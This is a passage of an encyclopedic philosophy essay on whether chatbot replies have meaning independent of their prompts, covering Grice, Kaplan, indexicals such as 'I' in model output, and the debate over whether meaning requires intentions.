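# Whether language model outputs have meaning independent of the prompt that elicits them

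## The question, and the different things called meaning

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Someone asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, "What is the capital of Spain?" and it replies, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Most users assume that the reply means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that it is true. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the reply means anything at all, and those who think it does disagree about where the meaning comes from. English words may have their meaning wherever they appear, or the meaning may depend on the user's question, on the people who wrote the model's training text, or on something inside the model.

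Stone and Stojnić (2026) use this example in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, and they took it from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. Stone and Stojnić also point out that much ordinary criticism of chatbots assumes their replies have meaning. People who complain that a model "hallucinated" a quotation are treating its reply as a false claim about a real text. Engineers who want a model to be honest likewise need replies that can be true or false.

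### How a prompt causes a reply

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it replies: the developer's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the user's latest message. Software splits this text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words such as "-ing". The model, a network with billions of adjustable numerical weights, then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, given everything before it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", a model might give "be" the highest probability. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the step on the longer text until the reply ends. After the question about Spain, "Madrid" is a likely first token, and after "Madrid",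 "is" becomes likely. Training sets the weights, first by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of human writing, then by using examples of good replies and people's rankings of replies.

The prompt is one of the causes of every reply. Changing "Spain" to "France" in a question about a country's capital makes "Paris" the likely answer instead of "Madrid". Nobody disputes this causal dependence, and the disagreement is about constitutive dependence, which is whether the prompt is part of what makes the reply mean what it does.

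Sunburn shows how a cause can also be constitutive, meaning part of what makes something the kind of thing it is. Suppose an afternoon on the beach gives someone a headache and a burn. The headache would still be a headache if something else had caused it, but the burn is sunburn only because the sun caused it. An identical burn from a lamp would not be sunburn. Whether a particular cause is constitutive has to be argued case by case.

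For the reply about Madrid, one way to ask is to keep the words and change the prompt. Suppose one user asks for the capital of Spain, another wants a translation of "Madrid es la capital de España", and another wants any English sentence of six words. All of them get "Madrid is the capital of Spain". If the sentence means the same each time, then these prompts caused it without fixing its meaning. If it means something different each time, the prompt had a constitutive part. (Sameness would not settle everything. A reply might still need some prompt or other in order to mean anything.)

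Metasemantics is the branch of philosophy that studies such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) contrasts a semantic theory, which assigns contents to the expressions of a language, with a metasemantic theory, which states the facts that give the expressions those contents. For example, a semantic theory assigns a certain city to the name "Madrid", and a metasemantic theory explains what makes "Madrid" the name of that city. Constitutive claims are common in metasemantics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* (2013), Hilary Putnam, Tyler Burge and others argued that the contents of our thoughts depend "in a constitutive manner" on things in the external world.

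The causal claim that a prompt helps produce an output does not imply the constitutive claim that it helps make the output mean what it does. When a traveller answers a stranger's question with "Madrid", the word already has its meaning. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a work on how to evaluate generative AI, describes outputs as "not fixed meanings waiting inside the model" but as products of the interaction between the prompt and the model's probabilities. This is right about how the text is produced, but extending it to the text's meaning requires a theory of meaning. *Measuring the Machine* draws on Charles Peirce's theory that meaning arises in a relation between a sign, its object and the sign's effect on an interpreter. Someone who rejects that theory can accept the whole account of prompting and keep a different view of meaning.

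### What words mean and what people mean by them

"Meaning" covers several things, and arguments about language models often go wrong by moving between them.

Standing meaning is what a word or sentence means by the conventions of its language, before any particular use. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* gives the example of "crepuscular", which means "active during dawn and dusk" even though most English speakers could not define it. A standing meaning changes only when enough speakers use the expression differently. "Beg the question" once meant only to assume what is in dispute, but after long misuse it now also means to raise the question.

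Content in context is the claim a sentence expresses on one occasion, once someone has resolved its pronouns, omissions and ambiguities. Stone and Stojnić's example is "She is happy". The standing meaning of "she" restricts it, roughly, to a single female individual who is neither speaker nor addressee. On different occasions, the sentence can be about a cat called Betty, a friend called Annie, or Annie's daughter. It can be called true or false only once the individual is settled.

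Speaker meaning is what a speaker means by an utterance, which may differ from what the words mean. The standard account is Paul Grice's, from 1957, which Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* breaks into three intentions. The speaker intends an audience to form a belief or respond in some other way, intends the audience to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be part of why the audience responds. Together, these make up a communicative intention. Someone who shouts "Fire!" to empty a theatre has a communicative intention, but if someone blurts out the word because of a nervous tic, they have no such intention and so, on Grice's account, mean nothing by it, even if everybody runs.

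The attitudes behind an utterance (the speaker's beliefs, wishes and plans) are also distinct from speaker meaning. For example, a liar who says the cheque is in the post means that it is, but does not believe it.

Stone and Stojnić describe a case in which all of these differ. A doctor wants a nurse to give Mary, the patient in Room 9, her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, which shows four, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He doesn't know that Mary has swapped rooms with another patient, Jane, or that his watch stopped an hour ago and it is now five. The standing meaning of the sentence is only that some female individual should receive her medication two hours after the time of speaking. Its content in context, on Stone and Stojnić's reading, is that Jane should receive hers two hours from then, at seven. The doctor meant that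 Mary should receive hers at six. His words reflect two false beliefs, about who is in the room and what time it is. A nurse who medicated Jane at seven could fairly claim to have followed the instruction, but would have done the wrong thing.

The case makes it hard to deny that content in context and speaker meaning can differ. It is less clear that content can do without a speaker's intentions. The doctor intended to point at Room 9, and someone who thinks that intentions settle what "she" picks out can say that this intention settled it, even though he also intended to speak of Mary. Stone and Stojnić add a variant in which the doctor accidentally sends the nurse a text message meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The nurse reads it as an instruction about a patient and carries out a test, though the doctor intended to tell the nurse nothing. But he still had a communicative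 intention, directed at his child. A language model may have no communicative intentions at all, and neither case covers a speaker like that.

These distinctions separate several questions about the Madrid example. The six words have a standing meaning in English. Whether they express, on this occasion, the claim that Madrid in Spain, not Madrid in Iowa, is the capital of Spain is a further question, as are whether Claude meant that by them and whether Claude believes it. Stone and Stojnić set aside whether Claude itself means anything and ask only about the sentence. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) draws a similar distinction between an agent's referring to something and a written word's referring to it. A photocopier doesn't refer to anyone, but the name "Shakespeare" on a copy it makes still refers to the poet.

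Green warns against inferring that a model's words have no linguistic meaning because the model has no communicative intent, and so no speaker meaning. This inference is a fallacy unless one also argues, as some philosophers do, that words need a speaker's intentions to have their meaning on an occasion. The reverse inference also fails, since a reply can be meaningful without a belief behind it. Leighton warns against confusing "intentionality", which philosophers use for the property of being about something, with having intentions. A system could lack communicative intentions and still produce text that was about Spain.

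### Borrowed meaning, and three uses of "intrinsic"

A photocopied page is meaningful because the page it copies is. This is derived meaning, which a thing has only because something else has meaning. Lederman and Mahowald, who call it "derivative", point out that no one has to supervise the copying. If a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and flies into a malfunctioning copier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare. The copied sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is just as true as the original, and a reader can learn his birth year equally well from either.

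Original content is content that a state has without borrowing it from any interpreter, author or designer. Human thoughts are the usual candidates. A thought about Madrid seems to be about Madrid whether or not anybody interprets it. Many philosophers hold that words ultimately get their meaning from thoughts. If so, a biographer's manuscript has derived meaning, just as a photocopy of it does. Lederman and Mahowald instead count the author's own inscriptions as having "basic" meaning, and stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce such inscriptions. On their view, the photocopy's meaning is still derived but the manuscript's is not. Calling a model's reply "merely derived" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the contrast is with original content or with basic meaning.

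The word "intrinsic" is also ambiguous. Someone who asks whether an output has intrinsic meaning may be asking whether it has meaning independently of the prompt, of any reader, or of all human language use.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) follows the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in calling a system's states and outputs intrinsically meaningful if they are meaningful in themselves, however outside interpreters read them. This independence from interpreters is different from independence from the prompt. If a woman asks her brother whether he has fed the cat and he says "Yes", what he has said depends on her question, but it is still meaningful. Meaning may also depend on a language having had speakers without depending on a reader being present. The sentences of a book in a locked vault plausibly keep their meaning with nobody there to read them, but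 they would have none if nobody had ever spoken the language.

No English word has meaning independent of all human language use, no matter who uses it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, observe that nothing in the sounds or letters of an expression gives it its meaning. Its meaning comes from conventions, which could have been different. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain. If words had to be meaningful apart from every human convention, neither a model's words nor a person's would qualify. It makes more sense to require this independence of thoughts, or of whatever states inside a model might resemble them.

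In a chat, the same person usually writes the prompt and reads the reply, so "the meaning comes from the user" is ambiguous. The source could be what the user typed, or it could be how the user interprets the reply, which is not part of the prompt.

### The competing answers

Five answers to the question of where a reply's meaning comes from recur in the literature.

- The words keep their conventional meaning whatever produced them, provided that they really are words and not marks that happen to look like words; Stone and Stojnić hold this, and so does Green.
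- The meaning is inherited, either through the training text from the people who used the words before, as Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, and Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argue for words that refer to things, or from the intentions of the model's designers, as *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* proposes.
- The model's own states supply it, through the roles that concepts play in relation to one another, according to Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, or through links to the world that some models acquire in training, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière.
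- It arises between user and model, a view that Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, develops by spreading the making of meaning over the human participants, the model, the texts behind it and the technical set-up.
- There is none, because meaning requires intentions that models lack, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue; Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the same verdict, which he thinks widely accepted theories deliver, and explains people's dealings with chatbots as a kind of fiction.

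The borders between these senses of meaning are not sharp. Leighton treats people's uptake and correction of what is said, and the coordination these allow, as constituting the content of symbols. This puts him near Denis, though he has in mind a whole social practice rather than a single conversation. As *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises his work, Stephen Cowley holds that people's own activity with language, not the model, adds all the meaning.

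The answers also differ on how the prompt bears on an output's meaning. If conventional meaning is all there is to explain, the prompt can help determine what "she" or "there" refers to, but not what "Madrid" means. Lederman and Mahowald count the prompt, together with the training text, as part of the human writing from which an output may derive its meaning, so on an inheritance view it can be one of a great many sources. For Denis, the prompt is a contribution to an exchange in which each turn conditions the next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing determines what "tall" means when a model uses it, but even they make an exception for a reply that is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt.

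Some of these positions are compatible because they concern different things. One can hold that the sentence about Madrid has its ordinary English meaning and also that Claude believes nothing about Spain. Denis argues that conversation with a machine is real, but he does not credit the machine with understanding or its replies with authority. Other positions conflict over the six words themselves. Stone and Stojnić hold that the words are a true English sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that they have no literal meaning and so are neither true nor false, although a reader can still use them to learn what the capital of Spain is.

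## What the prompt adds to what a reply says

Suppose one user asks "What is the capital of Spain?" and gets the reply "Madrid". Another asks "Where does your sister live?" and also gets "Madrid". The first reply means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and the second means that somebody's sister lives there. One could be true and the other false. If the Spanish court had stayed in Valladolid after moving there in 1601, Madrid might not be the capital today, but the sister could still live there. The meaning of a one-word reply therefore depends partly on the prompt.

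### From a question to a claim

Linguists often treat a question as the set of its possible answers. On this view, "What is the capital of Spain?" is the set of claims that Madrid is the capital, that Barcelona is, that Seville is, and so on. Once someone asks it, it becomes the question under discussion, which the next contribution should address. Stone and Stojnić regard the relation between question and answer as central to how people organise conversation, and observe that ChatGPT's replies also read as answers to the user's questions.

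A short answer picks one claim from the set of claims that makes up the question. For "What is the capital of Spain?", the set contains, for each city, the claim that it is the capital of Spain. For "Which city does your sister live in?", the set contains, for each city, the claim that the addressee's sister lives there. The reply "Madrid" names the same city in both cases, but it means that Madrid is the capital of Spain in the first and that the addressee's sister lives in Madrid in the second. The word supplies only the city, so the rest of the claim comes from the prompt.

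Replies differ in how much they depend on the prompt. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" names the city and states that it is the capital of Spain, so a reader needs the prompt at most to rule out Madrid, Iowa. "Yes", in reply to "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?", does neither and only affirms the claim in the user's question. A reply can also depend on earlier turns. If the user then asks "And of Portugal?", a reader needs that question to understand the reply "Lisbon", and needs the earlier question about Spain to understand "And of Portugal?"

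### Character and content

The philosopher David Kaplan devised the standard way of describing how a sentence's content varies with its context. As *Shifting perspective on indexicals* explains, Kaplan gives expressions two levels of meaning, character and content. In symbols, for a whole sentence:

character: contexts → contents

content: possible worlds → {true, false}

The character of a sentence is its standing meaning, which takes a context and returns a content. A context consists of a speaker, an addressee, a time, a place and whatever else the words may need. If Ana says "I live in Madrid", the content is that Ana lives in Madrid. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and this content is true in every world where she lives in Madrid and false in the others. If Luis says the same words, the character is the same but the content is about Luis. The content of a single word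 such as "I" is the person or thing it picks out.

The character of "you", its standing meaning, picks out the addressee. Radulescu (2023), in *Intentionalism and the Natural Interpretation of Discourses*, counts "you" as a pure indexical, a word whose standing meaning is enough to settle its referent in any context. In a chat, the addressee is normally the user, even if the prompt contains no information about who that is. Stone and Stojnić mention a similar puzzle about form letters from a bank, in which "you" refers to a customer whom the letter's designers never met. The referent of "you" therefore depends partly on facts outside the prompt. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, calls the text around a word "co-text" and the wider situation in which people use it "context". In these terms, the prompt is co-text and the user is part of the context.

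The word "that" usually depends more heavily on the surrounding text. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. She sent a link to one of them, and the reply began "Thank you for sharing that—it's a stunning piece." Stone and Stojnić take "that" and "it" to refer to the essay behind the link. Without her message, neither word would refer to anything. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essay, so if this reading is right, the reply was about a text the system had never processed.

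Whether someone counts as "tall" depends on a comparison class. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, when the average for boys his age is between 102 and 109. "Malik is quite tall" is true if he is being compared with other five-year-old boys and false if he is being compared with people in general. Suppose a user writes, "Malik is five and measures 130 cm. Is he tall for his age?" and the model replies, "Yes, he's quite tall." The prompt determines both who "he" is and which comparison class applies.

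### The trouble with "I"

"I" should be the easiest of these words to interpret. King, in *The Metasemantics of Contextual Sensitivity*, treats it as the paradigm pure indexical and wonders whether there are any others. Even "now" can cover a moment ("I am talking now") or an era ("People used to watch television shows on their television sets, but now they watch them on their computers"). The character of "I" picks out the speaker or, if someone else voices the words, the person who is communicating, as when an interpreter says "I" for a visiting minister.

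It is unclear what is speaking when a chatbot replies. *The Artificial Self* lists the instance, the model and the persona among the ways to draw the boundary around an AI system. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the user is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware running it. Keeling and Street (2026) examine another candidate, the "character", a person-like thing that a model simulates. They discuss Jonathan Birch's view that characters exist only as projections in the user's mind.

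What "I" refers to can decide whether a reply is true. Suppose someone who used Claude yesterday opens a new conversation today and gets the reply "I have never spoken with you before." The reply is true if "I" refers to an entity that exists only within this conversation, but false if it refers to the model, which also produced yesterday's replies.

Prompts that assign a model a role can also make it unclear what "I" refers to in a reply. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) prints replies that Llama 3.3 70B, a model made by Meta, gave after such prompts. When it was told that it was a researcher and asked who it was, it replied "I am a researcher". In another exchange, it was asked whether it was a large language model and replied "I am a large language model, but I'm also an engineer". The first half of that sentence is true of the model and the second half fits the role, so it is hard to find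 one referent for "I" that makes the whole sentence true.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) explains that chat software gives the model every message in the same form, with a header that states its role (Assistant, User or System). If a sentence moves from a User message to an Assistant message, only the header changes. That is enough to make "I" in the user's message and "I" in the reply refer to different things, but it doesn't settle whether "I" in the reply refers to a model, a conversation or a character.

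Recorded speech raises a similar problem, but the usual solution doesn't apply to chatbots. *Shifty Characters* discusses "I am not here now", which Kaplan's semantics predicts to be false whenever it occurs, although callers commonly take it to be true when they hear it on an answering machine. Briciu, in *Indexicals and Communicative Affordances*, defends the view that such devices let people perform utterances at a distance, so that "I" on the machine refers to the person who recorded the message. Anthropic's engineers trained the chatbot's model, but nobody composed or recorded "I have never spoken with you before" for it to play back.

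The one-word reply about the sister has the same difficulty, although it contains no pronoun. "Your" in the question refers to the addressee, so "Madrid" means that the addressee's sister lives in Madrid. If the addressee is a set of weights or a conversation, it has no sister, and the reply is false or, on some views about terms that refer to nothing, neither true nor false. If the developer's instructions describe a character whose sister lives in Madrid, the reply is correct within the fiction. The prompt then supplies both what the reply means and the only setting in which it is correct.

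### Intentions or rules

The standing meaning of a word like "that", "she" or "tall" doesn't settle what the word means in a particular use, even if we know who is speaking, to whom and when. King calls such words supplementives because something else has to supplement their standing meaning, and philosophers disagree about what.

Kaplan at first said a demonstration, typically a pointing gesture, determines what a word like "he" refers to. King reviews the difficulties with this view, several of which Kaplan saw himself. Someone who points at his friend Dan and says "He is a real estate agent" is also pointing at Dan's shirt. And often there is no gesture. King imagines sitting with a friend whose father has just died when an advertisement comes on for the football team the friend and his father used to watch together. If King says "I know you miss him", "him" refers to the father, though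 nobody has pointed at anything.

Kaplan later said that the speaker's intention fixes the referent. King thinks this asks too little of the speaker. Someone on a pier with thousands of people in view fixes on one distant swimmer, waves vaguely to the north and says "She looks like a strong swimmer." The companion has no way of telling who is meant, and King finds it implausible that "she" refers to that swimmer all the same. His own account has two conditions. An object o is the referent of a demonstrative when

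1. the speaker intends o to be its referent, and
2. a competent, attentive and reasonable hearer who knew the common ground of the conversation (what the parties take for granted) would know that the speaker intends o.

On this account, a preceding question helps with the second condition by making the speaker's intention easier to recognise. But nobody can know that a speaker has an intention if the speaker doesn't have it. If ChatGPT did not intend to refer to Guinzburg's essay, then neither condition held and "that" had no referent, however obvious her message made that reading.

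The rival theory is that rules of language alone determine what a pronoun refers to. Stojnić, Stone and the philosopher Ernie Lepore defend it in *Discourse and logical form* (2017), and Stojnić's book *Context and Coherence* (2021) argues for it at greater length and extends it to other context-sensitive words. They argue that conventions assign "he" and "she" to particular features of the context, just as a convention assigns "I" to the speaker. By "context" they mean a running list of candidate referents in order of prominence, which each new piece of the conversation reorders. In "A man walked in. He sat down", the phrase "a man" puts a new individual at the top of the list and moves everyone else down a place. "He" then refers to the highest-ranked candidate that is male and singular.

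The way that sentences connect also affects the ranking. One of Stone and Stojnić's examples is

Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him.

"Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. If Liz poked him because Phil tickled Stanley, "him" is Phil, the subject of the first half. If the two halves describe parallel actions, "him" is Stanley, because he is the object of the first half and "him" is the object of the second. Stone and Stojnić call these connections Result and Parallel, and hold that a rule for each connection makes a different person most prominent.

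An intentionalist can explain both readings just as well. A speaker who wants to compare what two people did to Stanley will intend "him" to be Stanley, and one who is describing Liz's revenge will intend Phil. To separate the theories, Stone and Stojnić turn to an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler:

Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her.

People find this odd. Kehler reports that they think the speaker has mistakenly used "her" for Reagan. If Parallel were only a clue to what the speaker had in mind, hearers should easily override it, since Thatcher is a woman, the speaker has just mentioned her, and it would make sense to say that Bush worships her. But according to Stone and Stojnić, the sentence still sounds odd even when the speaker immediately explains that "her" meant Thatcher. They conclude that Parallel is a rule that requires "her"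 to take its referent from the matching position in the first half. (Stressing "her" removes the oddity, but they say that the two halves are then no longer parallel.) Their argument needs this stronger requirement because, under the ranking rule alone, "her" would refer to the highest-ranked woman, who is Thatcher.

Radulescu responds to a similar argument by Stojnić about pointing. In the example, a speaker means to refer to Ann, but her arm gets stuck and she points at Sue while saying "She is happy." Stojnić holds that "she" refers to Sue. Radulescu replies that the audience may be reacting to something other than reference, such as the misdirected gesture, or may have misinterpreted the speaker, which any theory has to allow for. He then changes the case so that the audience knows the speaker has poor control of her arm. He finds that the sense that something has gone wrong disappears,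 even though the arm still points at Sue.

The same reply applies to the Thatcher and Reagan example. The oddity may show that the speaker chose a bad way to refer to Thatcher, without showing that "her" referred to Reagan. On King's account, "her" could also have referred to nobody, because a reasonable hearer could not have known at the time that the speaker intended Thatcher. The example is good evidence of a constraint that hearers cannot easily set aside, but it doesn't settle whether the constraint fixes reference directly or limits which intentions a speaker can get across. Pagin, in *Linguistic Conventions or Open-Ended Reasoning*, also doubts that convention plays as large a role as Stojnić thinks in ranking candidate referents or connecting sentences.

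Nowak and Michaelson (2019), in *Discourse and method*, raise a different objection. Two snow-filled channels, the U-notch and the V-notch, run down the same mountain, and a climber points and says, "That is the U-notch couloir." On the rule theory, the gesture puts one of the channels at the top of the list and "that" picks it out. But something has to make the gesture a pointing at one channel and not the other, and the familiar candidates are the direction of the arm, the climber's intention, or some mixture of the two. Nowak and Michaelson conclude that the theory still relies on the situation outside language, but at a different place in the explanation. They do allow that the rules may help explain reference when a pronoun takes its referent from earlier words. Since a chatbot cannot point, and many of its pronouns take their referents from earlier words, the rule theory is strongest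 for chatbots.

Even so, we can't use the rules to find the referent of "him" until we know whether the clauses are related by Result or Parallel. In a chat, the prompt can often make this clear. Suppose a user asks "What did they all do to Stanley?" and the reply is "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him." The question calls for a list of things done to Stanley, so the clauses are parallel and "him" is Stanley. If the user had asked "How did Liz react when Phil tickled Stanley?", the same reply would describe a result, and "him" would be Phil. A rule theorist can count the question as part of the discourse the rules apply to. An intentionalist treats the question as evidence of what the speaker had in mind, which it can't be if a model has nothing in mind.

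### Piggy-backing on the user

Ambiguity and context-sensitivity are Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main evidence that meaning requires intentions. They hold that a model has no intentions, so what it says with the word "tall" is indeterminate, "assuming that it is not piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". With this exception, they seem to concede that a prompt can determine what the word is used to say, as an intention would.

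Hattiangadi and Schoubye could respond that the user's intention still determines what the reply means. The user who asked whether Malik was tall for his age had five-year-olds in mind, and the reply borrows that comparison. Their paper gives a human example of such borrowing. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, without knowing whether the speaker meant the animal or the sports equipment, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." What she reports depends on the earlier speaker's intention, not hers. If piggy-backing works like this, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have conceded only that the intention behind a word need not belong to whoever produces it.

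Even this exception is awkward for them. Sita is deferring to the earlier speaker, and elsewhere in the paper they agree with Saul Kripke that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to defer. They deny that models can have such intentions, even implicit ones. So either a model's reply cannot borrow reference from the user's message, and they should drop the exception, or borrowing doesn't require an intention to defer. In the second case, they need to explain why a model can borrow from the user's message but not from the millions of people who wrote its training text.

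The exception would also cover only part of most replies. After "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?", the reply "Yes" can take its whole claim from the user. After "What is the capital of Spain?", the reply "Madrid" can take the part about being the capital of Spain, but not the city, which the user did not mention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this consequence in a similar case. Asked "Are there any mammals that can fly?", a chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The question makes it obvious which reading of "bat" is useful, but they hold that there is still no fact about what the word means there. In their view, a word has a standing meaning on an occasion only if the producer's attitudes connect it with the conventions of a language, and borrowing a comparison class from the user would not make "tall" an English word. So in the aside they concede that a prompt can fill a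 gap in what a reply says if the rest of the reply already has a meaning, but they deny that it has one.

### What the question cannot supply

A person's answers depend on questions in the same way. If a traveller says "Madrid" to a stranger who asks for the capital of Spain, and again to another who asks where the traveller's sister lives, she has made two different claims. Both are about the same city because the name already meant that city before either stranger asked.

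A stranger who asks for the capital of Spain raises every proposition of the form "x is the capital of Spain" without knowing which is true, so the question cannot supply the city. If "Madrid" got its whole meaning from the question, the stranger would learn nothing new from it. Kaplan's account of "I" has the same structure. The word has a fixed standing meaning, which he calls its character, and that meaning determines a different referent for each speaker.

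Durt goes further and concludes from the importance of context that words "carry no inherent meaning" and gain it only through use in particular contexts. Durt's examples are "bat" and the sentence "This is a very insightful paper", which can be praise or sarcasm. But context selects between two meanings that "bat" already has in English, and the remark works as sarcasm only because its words normally express praise. If Durt means that words acquired their standing meanings through a long history of use, that is plausible, but that use took place before the user typed the prompt.

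## The argument that outputs are meaningless without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that English words got their standing meanings from the conventions of English speakers. They deny that a word has its standing meaning when a language model produces it. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs.
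2. Language models lack these intentions and beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

If both premises are true, Claude's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would mean no more than an ant's trail that happened to form an English sentence. Any meaning it seemed to have would be ersatz meaning, which readers attribute by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text.

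### Where the premises come from

The idea that meaning requires intentions goes back to Grice's analysis of speaker meaning. On his analysis, a speaker means something only if the speaker intends to affect an audience, intends the audience to recognise this, and intends that recognition to be part of why the audience responds.

Suppose a traveller wants a stranger to believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain. If she leaves an atlas open where he will find it, she intends him to form the belief but doesn't intend him to notice that she is behind it. If she hands him the atlas and points, he can tell what she wants him to believe, but he believes it because of the map. If she just says "Madrid", she intends him to believe it, to recognise that she wants him to, and to believe it partly for that reason.

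Grice also hoped to explain what words mean in terms of what speakers mean. Stone and Stojnić recount that later philosophers used intentions to explain even which word someone has used. For example, "He noticed a weird racket in the closet" could contain the word for a noise or the word for a piece of sports equipment. According to David Kaplan, it contains whichever one the writer intended.

Kripke set a similar condition for passing on a name. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" can use it to refer to the emperor only if they intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If they decide instead to give the name to a pet aardvark, they don't meet the condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a word's history isn't enough to give it a meaning when somebody new produces it.

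The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot intend to refer to things it has had no contact with. Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw on this argument when they deny that models have the right intentions, but they recognize that people refer to Aristotle without having met him. They base most of their case on how models process text.

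### From "bat" to every word

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If she has, "bat" meant the animal, even though her listeners had good reason to think she meant the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention helped to settle what the word meant.

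Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other main example is the sentence "There is something in the boot." They hold that the intention of the speaker, Sita, partly determines whether she is speaking British English, in which a boot may be part of a car, or Canadian English. But in Toronto, among Canadians, she cannot use the sentence to assert that something is in the car, because she has no reason to expect anyone to understand her. On their view, literal meaning requires intentions, but conventions limit what a speaker can intend.

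Many words, unlike "bat" and "boot", don't have two established meanings. To extend their argument to every word, Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the philosopher David Lewis's idea that there are infinitely many possible languages. In one of them, the string "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means that whales are mammals. Nothing in the letters makes the string English, so something else has to connect an utterance of it with the conventions of English. They say that the speaker's attitudes make this connection. The speaker must have beliefs about what the words mean in the language, an intention to express a certain claim, and beliefs about how others will interpret it.

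This step is weaker than the examples it starts from. Two communities use "boot" differently, so Sita has two sets of conventions to choose between. But nobody has ever spoken a language in which the sentence about Madrid is about whales, so there are no such conventions for her to follow or reject. The existence of possible languages shows that something must connect an utterance with English, but it doesn't show that the connection is an intention, because the actual history of the words is an obvious alternative.

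Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that communication succeeds only if the audience understands what the speaker intends to communicate. But an utterance can have a literal meaning even when communication fails. The doctor who pointed at Room 9 failed to tell the nurse which patient he had in mind, but his words still gave her an instruction she could follow.

### Intentions that nobody has to think about

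Children talk long before they know what a linguistic convention is, and adults rarely think about what their words mean while speaking. It would be absurd if every meaningful word required a deliberate decision to follow the rules of English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree, and say the beliefs and intentions that meaningful speech requires can be implicit. Implicit attitudes need not consist of concepts or be expressible in words, but they show in behaviour.

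On their account, an implicit belief about what a word means is a correspondence between the word and a concept in the speaker's mind. Sita has two concepts for "bat", one of the animal and one of the equipment. An implicit intention is a connection from such internal representations to behaviour. If a belief containing her concept of the animal leads Sita to say "A bat is stuck in the window", then the role of that belief in producing the sentence is her intention to say that an animal is stuck there. This is much less demanding than Grice's analysis because Sita doesn't have to think about what her audience will recognise.

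Leighton objects that many ordinary uses of language lack Gricean intentions. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates, but is unlikely to intend for a parent to recognise an intention. "How's it going?" is often friendly and isn't meant to produce a belief. The meaning of an official's "I hereby sentence you" depends partly on the office and not on the official's private psychology.

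These are good objections to Leighton's use of Grice's three intentions as a condition of using language, but they are weaker against the implicit version. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the child's desire for the cookie leads her to produce a word she associates with wanting, and that someone who asks "How's it going?" is using words she understands. In the official's case, an intentionalist can separate the act from the words. A judge's authority makes the utterance a sentence of imprisonment, but the judge's knowledge of English may still be what connects the words with their meanings.

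It is harder to show that models fail to meet this lighter requirement. Stone and Stojnić give several reasons to doubt that chatbots have Gricean intentions. One stage of training uses a reward model, a second program that scores texts by how well they would continue a dialogue. Because it scores the text itself, the reward model may not consistently favour texts that convey a particular claim. The scores also reflect the preferences of the crowd workers who rated earlier replies, not what the current user believes. Many philosophers also think that intending something involves a commitment that limits what one goes on to consider, and it isn't clear that a chatbot's choice of text involves such a commitment.

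Models may still have implicit intentions. If an intention is only a connection between an internal state that corresponds to a word's meaning and the production of that word, then whether a model has one depends on its internal states. The argument is valid only if "intention" means the same thing in both premises. Models probably lack intentions in Grice's sense, but it is implausible that every meaningful utterance requires them. It is easier to accept that meaning requires implicit intentions, but we have to look inside a model before denying that it has them.

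### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić reject the requirement altogether, for people as well as machines. Their main evidence comes from speech errors.

Psychologists who study speech production divide it into stages. The speaker first forms a message, and a concept in it activates an entry in the mental lexicon, the speaker's store of words. The activation spreads to related entries, so the concept of a dog activates "dog" most strongly, but also "cat", "bark" and "bone". The speaker then selects the most active entry, a step called lexical selection, and in later stages fits the word into the sentence and works out its sounds. Sometimes the wrong entry is the most active, and the speaker says "cat" for "dog" or "tennis bat" for "tennis racket". An error at a later stage can swap the sounds of correctly selected words, turning "big feet" into "fig beet".

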